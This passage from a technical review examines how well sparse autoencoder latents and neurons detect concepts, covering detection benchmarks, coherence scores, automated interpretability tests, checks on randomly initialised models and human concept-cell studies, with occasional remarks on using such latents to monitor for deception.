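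### How well latents detect labelled concepts

The largest test of latents as detectors in language models is that of Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of latents in two Gemma models and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. Some of the texts without it were deliberately difficult, using a related word in a different sense. The mean AUROC was as follows:

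| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the mean activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Best latent, chosen with labelled training texts | 0.917 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 |
| Latent whose published description names the concept | 0.695 |

The scores of 0.695 and 0.917 in the table differ because, for most concepts, the autoencoder had a latent that was a fairly good detector, but it was often not the one with the matching description. Wu and colleagues partly attribute this to automatic labels, which tend to describe single words rather than broader ideas. The good latents did no better than counting words, though, so the test may not have required much understanding of the texts.

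Even the best of these scores would be low for monitoring a rare concept. If responses with and without the concept were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.942 would correspond to a $d'$ of 2.2. A threshold that caught half of the cases would then have a false-positive rate of 1.3%, and if the concept appeared in 1 of every 1,000 examples, only about 4% of the alarms would be correct. Wu and colleagues repeated their comparison using F1 with about 1% positive examples, and the order of the methods stayed much the same.

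A larger model does not seem to solve the problem. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared latents from a 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model, using the latents' descriptions as labels for texts. The larger model's latents had a higher F1 on chat conversations, which resemble the autoencoder's training data, but about the same on other kinds of text.

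Labels that people wrote without looking at any latent make for a harder test. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, used descriptions of 1,000 clinical trials in which annotators had marked 167 attributes of the criteria for taking part. For each attribute, Shen chose the best of 65,536 latents on half of the trials and scored it on the other half:

| | Mean F1 | Attributes with F1 above 0.5 | Attributes with F1 above 0.7 |
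|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder latents | 0.399 | 58 | 28 |
| Random directions | 0.221 | 19 | 4 |
| Neurons | 0.137 | 5 | 0 |

Latents were clearly better than the alternatives, but about two thirds of the attributes had no single latent with an F1 above 0.5. The random directions are a useful baseline because, with 65,536 candidates, some will match an attribute by luck or because the attribute is common. The neurons were at a disadvantage because there were far fewer of them to choose from and Shen kept only the two largest activations for each token.

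Results for images are similar. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched latents to 312 annotated attributes of birds, such as a striped belly, and to the objects in everyday scenes. They subtracted the F1 of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, because a larger collection of random latents also contains better matches. Every autoencoder scored well below a linear probe. The match improved in all four designs they tested when they allowed up to three latents per attribute and counted the attribute as present if any of them was active.

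A latent can match an attribute well while responding to something that merely accompanies it. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues edited photographs to change a single attribute, such as making a bird's solid breast spotted, and recorded whether the matched latents switched on or off accordingly. In one design, larger autoencoders had better F1 scores on the bird photographs but responded less reliably to the edits.

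Combining latents with "or" also adds together their false alarms. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) selected small groups of latents for nouns, verbs and other word classes and tested them on new sentences. Recall was very high, but precision was limited. False alarms reduce precision more when the concept is rare. Ten "deception" latents with a false-positive rate of 0.001 each could together reach a rate of 0.01. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would then be about 8%, even with a recall of 0.9.

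## Coherence scores and tested explanations

Precision and recall require labelled inputs, and an autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents whose concepts nobody has named. Researchers can score a latent without labels by measuring how similar the inputs that activate it are to one another, or by having a language model describe the latent and testing whether the description predicts its activity on new inputs.

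### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, developed the MonoSemanticity score for units in image models. The calculation needs a second, already trained image model, which turns each test image into a vector, its embedding. Images with similar content tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, $s_{nm}$, measures how similar images $n$ and $m$ are. The researcher then rescales the unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two rescaled activations, $\tilde a_n$ and $\tilde a_m$:

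$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

*MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form. Pach and colleagues print an equation that divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight. Under that equation, a latent fully active on 100 of 50,000 images would score about 0.000003 if every pair of those 100 images had a similarity of 0.8. Pach and colleagues report scores as high as 1.00, so they must have divided by the total weight.

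The embeddings supply information that is missing from the response table. With them, a score can distinguish the cat-and-dog version of unit 2 from the cat-and-car version, because cats look more like dogs than like cars. For the examples below, assume that two images of the same concept have a similarity of 0.8, a cat and a car 0.1, and a cat and a dog 0.5:

| Images that activate the unit | Score |
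|---|---|
| Two nearly identical cats (similarity 0.95) | 0.95 |
| 100 cats | 0.80 |
| 100 cats and 1 car | 0.79 |
| 50 cats and 50 dogs | 0.65 |
| 50 cats and 50 cars | 0.45 |
| 50 cats at full strength and 50 cars at a tenth of it | 0.68 |

The first row shows that the score ignores recall. A unit that fires on just two images has only one pair to average, so it scores 0.95 however many other cats it misses. The third row shows that a rare second trigger barely lowers the score. Only 100 of the 5,050 pairs combine the car with a cat, and (4,950 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.1)/5,050 is 0.79. A weak second trigger also has little effect, because a pair of images that are each at a tenth of full strength gets a hundredth of the weight. The cat-and-car unit in the last row therefore scores slightly higher than the "pet" unit.

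Another limitation is that the score measures resemblance, and instances of a concept need not resemble each other. A latent that responded to anything transparent would be active on jellyfish, windows and wine glasses, and would probably get a low score despite having one meaning. Pach and colleagues leave text for future work. This limitation could be a serious problem for safety when the score is applied to text, because an embedding dominated by topic would place a forged invoice and a diplomat's lie far apart even though both are deceptive.

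Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgement in a study with 1,000 questions and 71 participants. For each question, participants saw the 16 images that most activated one unit beside the 16 that most activated another, and chose the set whose images looked more alike. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was only 55.7%, close to chance, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by between 0.8 and 0.9. This is good evidence that large differences in the score correspond to visible differences between the images that activate units most strongly. But participants never saw images that activated the units more weakly, so the study can't show whether the score detects a second meaning in those images.

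### Scores of neurons and latents

Pach and colleagues scored neurons and latents at five points in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The best original neuron scored 0.01 at every point. The best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.91 when the autoencoder had one or two times as many latents as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. One latent that fires on two copies of the same photograph is enough to produce a best score of 1.00, so the scores of typical latents are more informative. In an autoencoder with the same number of latents as neurons, about 90% of the latents scored higher than the neurons. Scores generally rose as the autoencoder grew to four times the layer's width, then fell.

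Part of the gap between neurons and latents may come from the rescaling step. A neuron that takes both positive and negative values usually has a rescaled activation near the middle of the range for most images, so nearly every pair of images contributes to its score. Suppose there are a thousand equally common concepts, and a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 for cats and 0.5 for everything else. Nearly all of the weight falls on pairs without cats, so the neuron scores 0.10, the similarity of two unrelated images. Subtracting the 0.5 would raise its score to 0.80. An autoencoder's rectifier and learned constants do this subtraction for its latents, which also raises their lifetime sparseness. Comparing latents with neurons that had also gone through a threshold would be fairer.

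Averages over whole autoencoders are much lower than the best scores. *Beyond the Hard Budget* reports a mean MonoSemanticity score of 0.498 for latents trained on CLIP's representations of ImageNet photographs, with 32 latents active per image. Their mean class purity was 0.220, so on average about a fifth of the images that activated a latent came from its most common class. For an image classifier trained on labels, the mean MonoSemanticity score was lower, at 0.346, but class purity was slightly higher, at 0.244, so the two measures rank the models differently. Some difference between the measures is expected, because a latent for "striped" should activate on images from many classes.

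One latent in Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' CLIP autoencoder ranked 426th by score among thousands, even though it responded to unrelated subjects. The five images that activated it most strongly were of polar bears and ice, but those that activated it more weakly included sports and food. It was coherent only at the top of its activation range, where people usually look when they label a latent.

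Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues responded by making the score part of the training objective. Comparing every pair of images is too slow for this, but they found that three running totals are enough. If $\mathbf{h}_n$ is the embedding of image $n$, scaled to length 1, then

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_n \tilde a_n \mathbf{h}_n \right\rVert^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2}{\left(\sum_n \tilde a_n\right)^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2}.$$

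The subtracted terms remove the pairs that compare an image with itself. Without them, the score would be the squared length of the weighted sum of embedding vectors, divided by the squared total weight. That ratio is the square of the index $L$ that Mazurek and colleagues recommend for orientation, with embeddings in place of angles, so it also applies to concepts that do not lie on a circle. For 65,536 images, the shortcut cut the computation from about 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds.

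Their training penalty, MonoLoss, is one minus the average score of the active latents in each batch of images. In one CLIP autoencoder, it raised the mean score from 0.361 to 0.514, while the share of variance the autoencoder reconstructed fell only from 0.786 to 0.781. The polar bear latent became active mostly on polar bears and other bears throughout its activation range. Class purity also improved for every combination of image model and autoencoder design, in the best case from 0.152 to 0.723.

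Once a score is a training target, a high value is no longer independent evidence that training has worked. Class purity is a useful check because it relies on labels that the penalty did not use. However, neither the score nor class purity counts misses, so a latent could improve on both by ceasing to respond to unusual-looking members of its concept. An autoencoder trained this way therefore also needs a test of recall.

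### How the embedding model affects the score

The MonoSemanticity score has no fixed chance level. If a unit fires at random, its score is the average similarity between two images, which depends on the embedding model. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports this average for a set of natural photographs. It was 0.07 for DINOv3, a purely visual model, but 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP, which learned from images and text. CLIP's embeddings are concentrated around a common direction, so even unrelated photographs have fairly similar embeddings.

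A high average similarity between image embeddings inflates the score. In the experiments of Filus and Pokuciński, both scores and average similarities were highest with CLIP embeddings, intermediate with BLIP2 and lowest with DINOv3. A score of 0.6 would be only slightly above chance with CLIP but far above it with DINOv3. Researchers could make scores more comparable by subtracting the average similarity and dividing by one minus that average, which turns 0.6 into 0.17 for CLIP and 0.57 for DINOv3. Pach and colleagues used DINOv2 embeddings, and the near-zero scores of their original neurons suggest that DINOv2's average similarity is also low.

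In a stricter check on CLIP, Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. The MonoSemanticity score barely differed between the three, for either bird photographs or everyday scenes, while their own score for matching latents to labelled attributes dropped sharply without training. High average similarity between images may partly explain the small differences in MonoSemanticity, especially for the bird photographs. Any report of a score needs to include its value for random activations on the same images.

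Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative that needs no embedding model. They describe each image by the set of latents that are active on it, counting a latent as active if it exceeds its own average activation on the training data. For two images with sets $B$ and $B'$, the similarity is

$$\frac{|B \cap B'|}{|B \cap B'| + \alpha\,|B \setminus B'| + \beta\,|B' \setminus B|},$$

where the numerator is the number of latents active on both images, and the other two terms count those active on only one. The formula comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of how people judge similarity. Filus and Pokuciński set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, so the similarity is the number of shared latents divided by the number active on either image. If each image activates ten latents and they share four, it is 4/16, or 0.25. A latent's Tversky score is the average over up to 1,000 random pairs of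 the images that activate it. The reasoning is that a latent for bird wings should usually be active alongside latents for beaks and feathers, whereas the companions of a cat-and-car latent should vary.

The Tversky and MonoSemanticity scores agreed well where the embeddings were least concentrated. For autoencoders trained on DINOv3, the correlation across latents was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations, but it varied more for CLIP. In one disagreement, a latent active on a mix of animals, textures, boats and food had a Tversky score of 0.05, and another active on islands and musical instruments had 0.12. Their MonoSemanticity scores were both about 0.3, but in the opposite order.

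The Tversky score, though, depends on the autoencoder under test, which supplies the descriptions of the images. If its other latents are poor, the measure of similarity is poor too. The minimum score also depends on sparsity. Two images that activate the same latent share at least that one, so the minimum is 1/19 (about 0.05) with ten latents active per image and 1/127 (about 0.008) with 64. A latent for a broad property such as "transparent" would again score low, since a jellyfish and a window have little else in common.

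### Automated interpretability

Coherence scores do not reveal what a unit responds to. Automated interpretability produces a description and a score for it. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced the method, which has three steps:

1. Give a language model, the explainer, some texts together with the unit's activation on each token, and ask for a short description of what activates the unit.
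2. Give the description, without the activations, to a language model that acts as a simulator, and have it predict the unit's activation on each token of other texts.
3. Compare the predictions with the real activations, for example by computing their correlation.

A good score means that the description carries enough information to predict when the unit is active. The method requires no labelled dataset, since the unit's own activations provide the correct answers. OpenAI applied it, with GPT-4 in both roles, to all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000, or 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. A low score can mean that the neuron is polysemantic, but it can also mean that the explainer missed the pattern, that the pattern is too complicated for a short description, or that people have no word for the concept.

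Even the high scores were less reliable than they seemed. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. By that stricter test, the descriptions in which GPT-4 had the most confidence had high error rates. The results differ partly because of the choice of test texts, since OpenAI scored its descriptions on a mixture of each neuron's strongest examples and random text.

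Bricken and colleagues point out that for a rarely active unit, such a mixture mainly tests whether the description can distinguish strong activations from zero. They add that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged only by their top examples. They therefore divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One member of the team rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. On a scale where anything above 8 meant fairly interpretable, the median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that the rater could not guess what the typical neuron stood for. Claude then wrote descriptions and used them to predict activations for 540 tokens per unit, and its predictions were also significantly better for latents than for neurons. For both latents and neurons, the results depend on how well the description fits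 the whole range, but the latents' stronger activations fitted their descriptions better than their weaker ones did.

They also asked Claude to use each description to predict which tokens the unit makes the model more likely to produce next, information the explainer had not seen. Half of the candidates were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons. This test is harder to pass for a description that fits the activating texts only by luck.

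Predicting an activation for every token is expensive, so researchers often replace the simulation with yes-or-no questions. In "detection", a language model reads several texts and says which should activate the unit. In "fuzzing", it sees texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the unit. The research organisation EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. These cheaper tests made it practical to score whole autoencoders, but they discard information about how strongly a unit responds.

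### How a second meaning can escape the test

Zhang and Wang describe a latent that responds to two unrelated triggers, mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, which together occur on about 0.01% of tokens. An explainer happens to see only Socrates examples and writes "mentions of Socrates". If the researcher tests this description on 1,000 random tokens, there is a 90% chance that neither trigger occurs. A judge who always predicts that the latent is inactive then gets every answer right, and the description gets a perfect score even though it omits mentions of Los Angeles.

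The same problem arises in reverse for a latent that is active nearly everywhere, because a random sample contains almost no inactive examples. Asking for the activation strength in, say, ten equal bins between zero and the maximum may not help. If one outlier reaches 100 while the other activations lie between 0 and 9, the others all fall into the lowest bin, and the test cannot check whether the description explains the differences between them.

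Zhang and Wang's alternative is Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation, or DAME. For each latent, they split the test inputs into low, medium and high activation by quantiles of that latent's activations, so that outliers cannot distort the groups. In each question, a language model sees one input from each group, without its activation, and ranks the three by expected activation using only the latent's description. The latent's score is the share of questions in which the whole order is correct, which would be one in six by guessing. For the Socrates latent, some of the high-activation examples would be about Los Angeles, and a model given a description that mentions only Socrates would misplace them.

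A test on 80 artificial features compared each feature's correct description with one that swapped the triggers for high and medium activation. Both descriptions are equally good at predicting whether the feature is active at all. DAME gave the correct description the higher score for all 80 features. Predicting binned activation strength did so for 67, and none of the yes-or-no methods did so for more than 22.

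A latent can be monosemantic in the ordinary sense and still get a low DAME score, because its description must also predict the order of its activations. For example, a latent could respond only to Arabic text, with activations that vary for reasons nobody understands. If all three excerpts in a question are Arabic, the description "Arabic text" gives no clue to their order, so the latent scores low. Low scores therefore need a follow-up look at the examples, to see whether they show a second meaning or just unexplained differences in strength. DAME can also miss a second meaning that is much rarer than the first, because few questions will include it.

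### Latents with a large share of the activation

The "dominance" in DAME's name refers to how much of an autoencoder's total activation a latent accounts for. On input $x$, the dominance of latent $i$ is

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|},$$

so a latent with an activation of 3 out of a total of 10 has a dominance of 0.3. In the autoencoders that Zhang and Wang examined, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active ones together accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input. In some autoencoders they accounted for more than 30%. An average that gives every latent equal weight says little about these few, although they appear in a large share of the explanations that someone would build from the autoencoder.

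Zhang and Wang therefore ranked latents by their average dominance and scored each quarter separately, using more than 28,000 latents from over 600 autoencoders. In the most dominant quarter, the language model got the order right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The most dominant quarter scored lower in 65% of the autoencoders. The gap was largest for two designs that keep a fixed number of latents active, either per input (5.1 percentage points) or on average over a batch (5.9). It was absent for two others, whose latents were active more often. The gap persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions, compared latents with similar firing frequencies, or changed the language models that wrote and judged the descriptions.

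The gap of about two points is small, and the least dominant latents were not easy to describe either. The result still deserves attention because the latents that account for the most activation would ideally be the clearest. In a separate experiment using artificial data with known concepts and no language model, dominant latents were again less likely to fire within a single concept.

The dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many such near-duplicates as the average active latent. Some of these pairs look unrelated from their activations alone. In an autoencoder for a small Pythia model, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Both were active on only 7 of the 366 tokens that activated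 either. But their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations at positions where both latents were inactive made the same word, "aim", more likely.

Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. Each of the two latents can have coherent inputs and an accurate description, yet a reader of the descriptions would expect the latents to have different functions. Coherence scores and explanation tests cannot detect this because they use only the inputs that activate a latent, not what its direction contributes to the model. Dominance does not measure that contribution either, since a latent can account for a large share of the activation but have little effect on the output.

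### Autoencoders trained on random models

If automated interpretability measures what a model has learned, an autoencoder trained on a model that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), and another randomised those too. They also tested the models as they were before training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

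They then trained autoencoders on each version, had a language model describe 100 latents from each, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained versions had a clearer advantage.

The structure probably comes from the text. Suppose the input to a random layer is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a long list of mostly inactive features, such as which word is present, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$. This changes the directions but keeps the same features, which are just as sparse, so an autoencoder can still find them. Random networks of model neurons similarly preserved the selectivity of their inputs. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues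 also found signs that random layers with a rectifier can make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which of the two effects matters more.

The latents in trained and random models did respond to different things. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The entropy is 0 bits if a latent is active on a single token and 3 bits if it is equally active on eight. In trained models, it increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, it generally stayed low because the latents tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. Such latents are very easy to describe. The explanation "active on the word 'lie'" would almost perfectly predict the activation of a latent that responds only to that word, in a trained or a random model, but a monitor that relied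 on this latent would miss every lie that does not contain the word.

Critics of the result focused on this point. In a discussion thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter blamed the evaluation methods and offered to bet that the latents of random models are much worse. Another noted that single-token latents are the easiest to explain, and said a random model would not yield, for example, a latent that tracks a token's position in the text. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had already trained an autoencoder on a shuffled version of their one-layer model. They found many single-token latents, along with others they could not interpret, which fired on seemingly arbitrary pieces of recognisable contexts.

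These replies defend autoencoders more than they defend the score. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders find something in trained models, not that they find nothing. If critics can see a difference in quality that the score doesn't reflect, that supports this claim. The remedy is to report a randomised model's score alongside the trained model's, and to check separately how many latents merely detect a token.

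Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, they initialized each latent's direction at random and kept its cosine similarity with that starting direction at 0.8 or above throughout training. On Gemma-2-2B, these autoencoders scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones.

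The 0.87 is less damaging than it first appears. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still rotate 37 degrees away from it, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that start. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when a latent fires, which is all that automated interpretability tests. Still, the score fell by only 0.03 when every direction had to stay close to a random vector, so it is poor evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own directions.

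Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. They then trained autoencoders with as many latents as features. All four designs reconstructed 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Even if every latent had an accurate description, most of the rare features would have no latent of their own. If no latent's description matches a rare concept such as deception, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

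## What the choice of test inputs can show

A response table covers only the inputs or concepts that the researcher tried. If the test set contains no cars, a unit that responds to both cats and cars looks like a cat unit on every measure described so far. How much a test can rule out depends on how many concepts it covers and how the researcher picked them.

### Concept cells

The human recordings that revived the dispute over grandmother cells came from patients with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded 993 units in eight such patients. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. About a third of the units were single cells, and the rest were combined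 spikes from several cells.

In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, including some that the researchers had chosen after interviewing the patient. For each picture that produced a response in at least one unit, the researchers showed three to eight different views of the same subject in a later session. A response had to exceed the unit's baseline by five standard deviations and contain at least two spikes.

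In the later sessions, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and these units responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average. Of these units, 51 responded consistently to different views of the same person, animal, building or object, with a median AUROC of 0.94. One responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but not to photographs of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Eight of the 132 units responded to both an individual and the matching name.

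Researchers now call such units concept cells, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each one stands for a single concept. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. The sessions also tested only a tiny part of what a patient can recognise. If there were 10,000 concepts and each of the 993 recorded units responded to only one, a random set of 94 pictures would include the triggers of only about nine units. The researchers found many more responsive units than that, although their pictures were not random and many of the units combined several cells.

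### Estimating how many things a cell responds to

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into an estimate. Let $a$ be the share of all the things a person can recognise that activate a given cell. If the cell either responds or doesn't, the probability of $r$ responses to $S$ random pictures is

$$P(r \mid a) = \binom{S}{r} a^r (1-a)^{S-r}.$$

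They first treated every value of $a$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to work out which values remained plausible after each recording session. The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent of one another, that the cells are too, and that all the cells share the same $a$.

The data came from 1,425 units in 34 sessions, with an average of 42 units and 88 pictures per session. The best estimate of $a$ was 0.54%, or 1.2% under a looser criterion that counted responses three standard deviations above baseline. An adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so at 0.54% each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. If the region has about a billion neurons, each object would activate about 5 million.

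Waydo and colleagues regard the estimate as an upper bound, because electrodes tend to miss silent cells and familiar pictures probably produce more responses than unfamiliar ones. There is also a bias in the other direction, because some of the unresponsive units may have nothing to do with recognising objects. Leaving out half of them raised the estimate to 0.9%. The cells might also signal that something is familiar or recent, in which case each might respond to only a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is currently tracking.

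The weakest assumption is that all cells share the same $a$. With $a$ at 0.54%, the model predicts about 16 responsive units in an average session, but only about 8 responded. The number of pictures that produced a response was 16.4, close to the predicted 17.9. The responses were therefore concentrated in fewer cells than the model predicts.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested the assumption on later recordings of 1,194 units in the hippocampus, with an average of 97 pictures per session. The last two columns show what their fitted values predict:

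| Pictures that activated the unit | Units observed | Predicted if $a$ is 0.26% for all units | Predicted if $a$ is 2.6% for 6% of units and 0.1% for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 or more | 32 | 3 | 33 |

A single value of $a$ cannot explain why so many units responded to nothing while 32 responded to three or more pictures. A model with two groups of units, each with its own value of $a$, fits the hippocampal data well but fits data from the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex poorly. Out of 10,000 things, a unit in the small group would respond to about 260 and one in the large group to about 10. The average across all units is about 25, but almost no unit would respond to that many.

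A cell can also respond to a picture without standing for what the picture shows, because seeing one thing brings others to mind. Magyar and Collins express this as

$$a = \frac{(\text{concepts active at once}) \times (\text{concepts per cell})}{\text{total number of concepts}}.$$

After allowing for units that mix two cells, they estimated $a$ at about 0.06% for the large group. If a person stores a million concepts, counting individual memories, the numerator is 600. If each picture activated 20 concepts, a cell would stand for about 30 concepts.

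### An upper bound for a silent unit

Magyar and Collins could estimate such small values because they had over a thousand units. For a single unit, the evidence is much weaker. Suppose that it responds to a share $p$ of all concepts and that a researcher tests it on $n$ concepts drawn at random. The chance that it is silent for all of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

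$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Random concepts without a response | Upper bound on the share | Triggers still possible among 10,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30 |

A unit that responds to none of 100 random concepts could still respond to about 300 of 10,000, or 3%. Applying the method of Waydo and colleagues to one such unit gives nearly the same bound, 2.9%. If a unit has only one second trigger among 10,000 concepts, a researcher would have to test 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

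*The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* argues that such exhaustive testing is unnecessary, because a cell in a dense distributed code should respond often even to a small, varied set of stimuli. This is a good argument against dense codes, since a unit that responds to half of all concepts would be silent for ten random ones only about once in a thousand tries. But it does not rule out intermediate cases. A unit with 100 triggers among 10,000 concepts has a 37% chance of being silent for 100 random ones, and few people would call such a unit monosemantic.

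The number $n$ counts concepts, not images. A hundred photographs of dogs test one concept, or a few if breeds count separately. In the later sessions of Quian Quiroga and colleagues, patients saw about 89 pictures, but most were repeated views of about 14 people and things. Fourteen concepts chosen at random would give an upper bound of 19%.

The bound also assumes that the researcher picked the unit before seeing the results. If someone scanned 10,000 latents that each respond to 3% of concepts, and kept those that responded to none of 100 random concepts, about 480 would pass by chance. Those latents would need a second test on new concepts, for the same reason that a selectivity index needs held-out data.

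### When the inputs are not a random sample

The bound applies only to the collection from which the researcher drew the concepts. Testing a cell with a hundred random pictures of famous people gives no bound on its responses to music. Magyar and Collins suggest that some of their nearly silent cells might respond readily to tunes, and that some of the more active ones might not respond at all. Similarly, testing a latent with a hundred concepts drawn from news articles gives no bound on its responses to computer code.

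The familiar pictures in the human studies probably made cells look less selective than they are. A test set can also make cells look more selective, by leaving out the other things they are most likely to respond to. In *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) asked patients how strongly they associated various people and places. When a cell responded to more than one of these, they were typically related. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) reports that the Jennifer Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to other members of the cast. A set of pictures chosen to be as different from each other as possible would usually miss such a pair.

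Varied picture sets can hide graded responses too. *Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe* used images from narrow categories, such as insects and clothes, and found units that responded to several members of one category with different strengths. According to the paper, earlier studies that reported all-or-none responses had used varied sets, designed to find as many responsive units as possible.

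The share of units that count as selective also depends on the test set. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* classified 45% of hippocampal units as selective because they responded significantly more strongly to one image than to all the others in a set of about six. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found 339 responsive units among 1,415. They set aside the 25 that responded to more than one stimulus, so the remaining 314 each responded to exactly one. They also note that any of their unresponsive units might have qualified if its preferred concept had been in the set.

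It makes sense to test a unit on both random and closely related concepts. Random concepts give an upper bound on how many triggers the unit has, and closely related concepts are the best place to look for a second trigger. For a "deception" latent, related concepts would include fiction, sarcasm, secrecy and honest mistakes.

### Do selective cells stay selective on other inputs?

Some evidence suggests that selectivity on one kind of input carries over to others. Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, recorded 99 cells in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. They used eight silhouettes, including a camel, a lamp and a jeep, as well as gradual blends between pairs of shapes and versions of each shape that varied in size, position and orientation. For each cell, they computed lifetime sparseness separately on each set.

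Cells that were selective on one set tended to be selective on the others. The correlation in selectivity across cells was 0.70 between two series of blends, and 0.76 between the original shapes and the changes in size. In another 28 cells, lifetime sparseness for 80 silhouettes correlated at 0.68 with that for 480 natural textures. A cell that responds to few shapes will probably respond to few textures too, so gaps in a test set are somewhat less worrying.

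Part of the agreement comes from background firing, which lowers a cell's sparseness score on every set. When Zhivago and Arun subtracted it, the correlation between cells' scores for shapes and textures fell to 0.42, so one score accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. An earlier study found no clear correlation between cells' tuning for curvature and for the proportions of rectangles, but Zhivago and Arun suspect that some of these properties varied too little in that study to reveal one.

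These results show how many inputs activate a cell, but not whether those inputs are related. A cell that responds to 1% of shapes and 1% of textures is selective on both sets, but the shapes and textures it responds to may have nothing in common. A high firing threshold alone could produce the correlation, just as a low bias is enough to give an untrained artificial neuron high lifetime sparseness.

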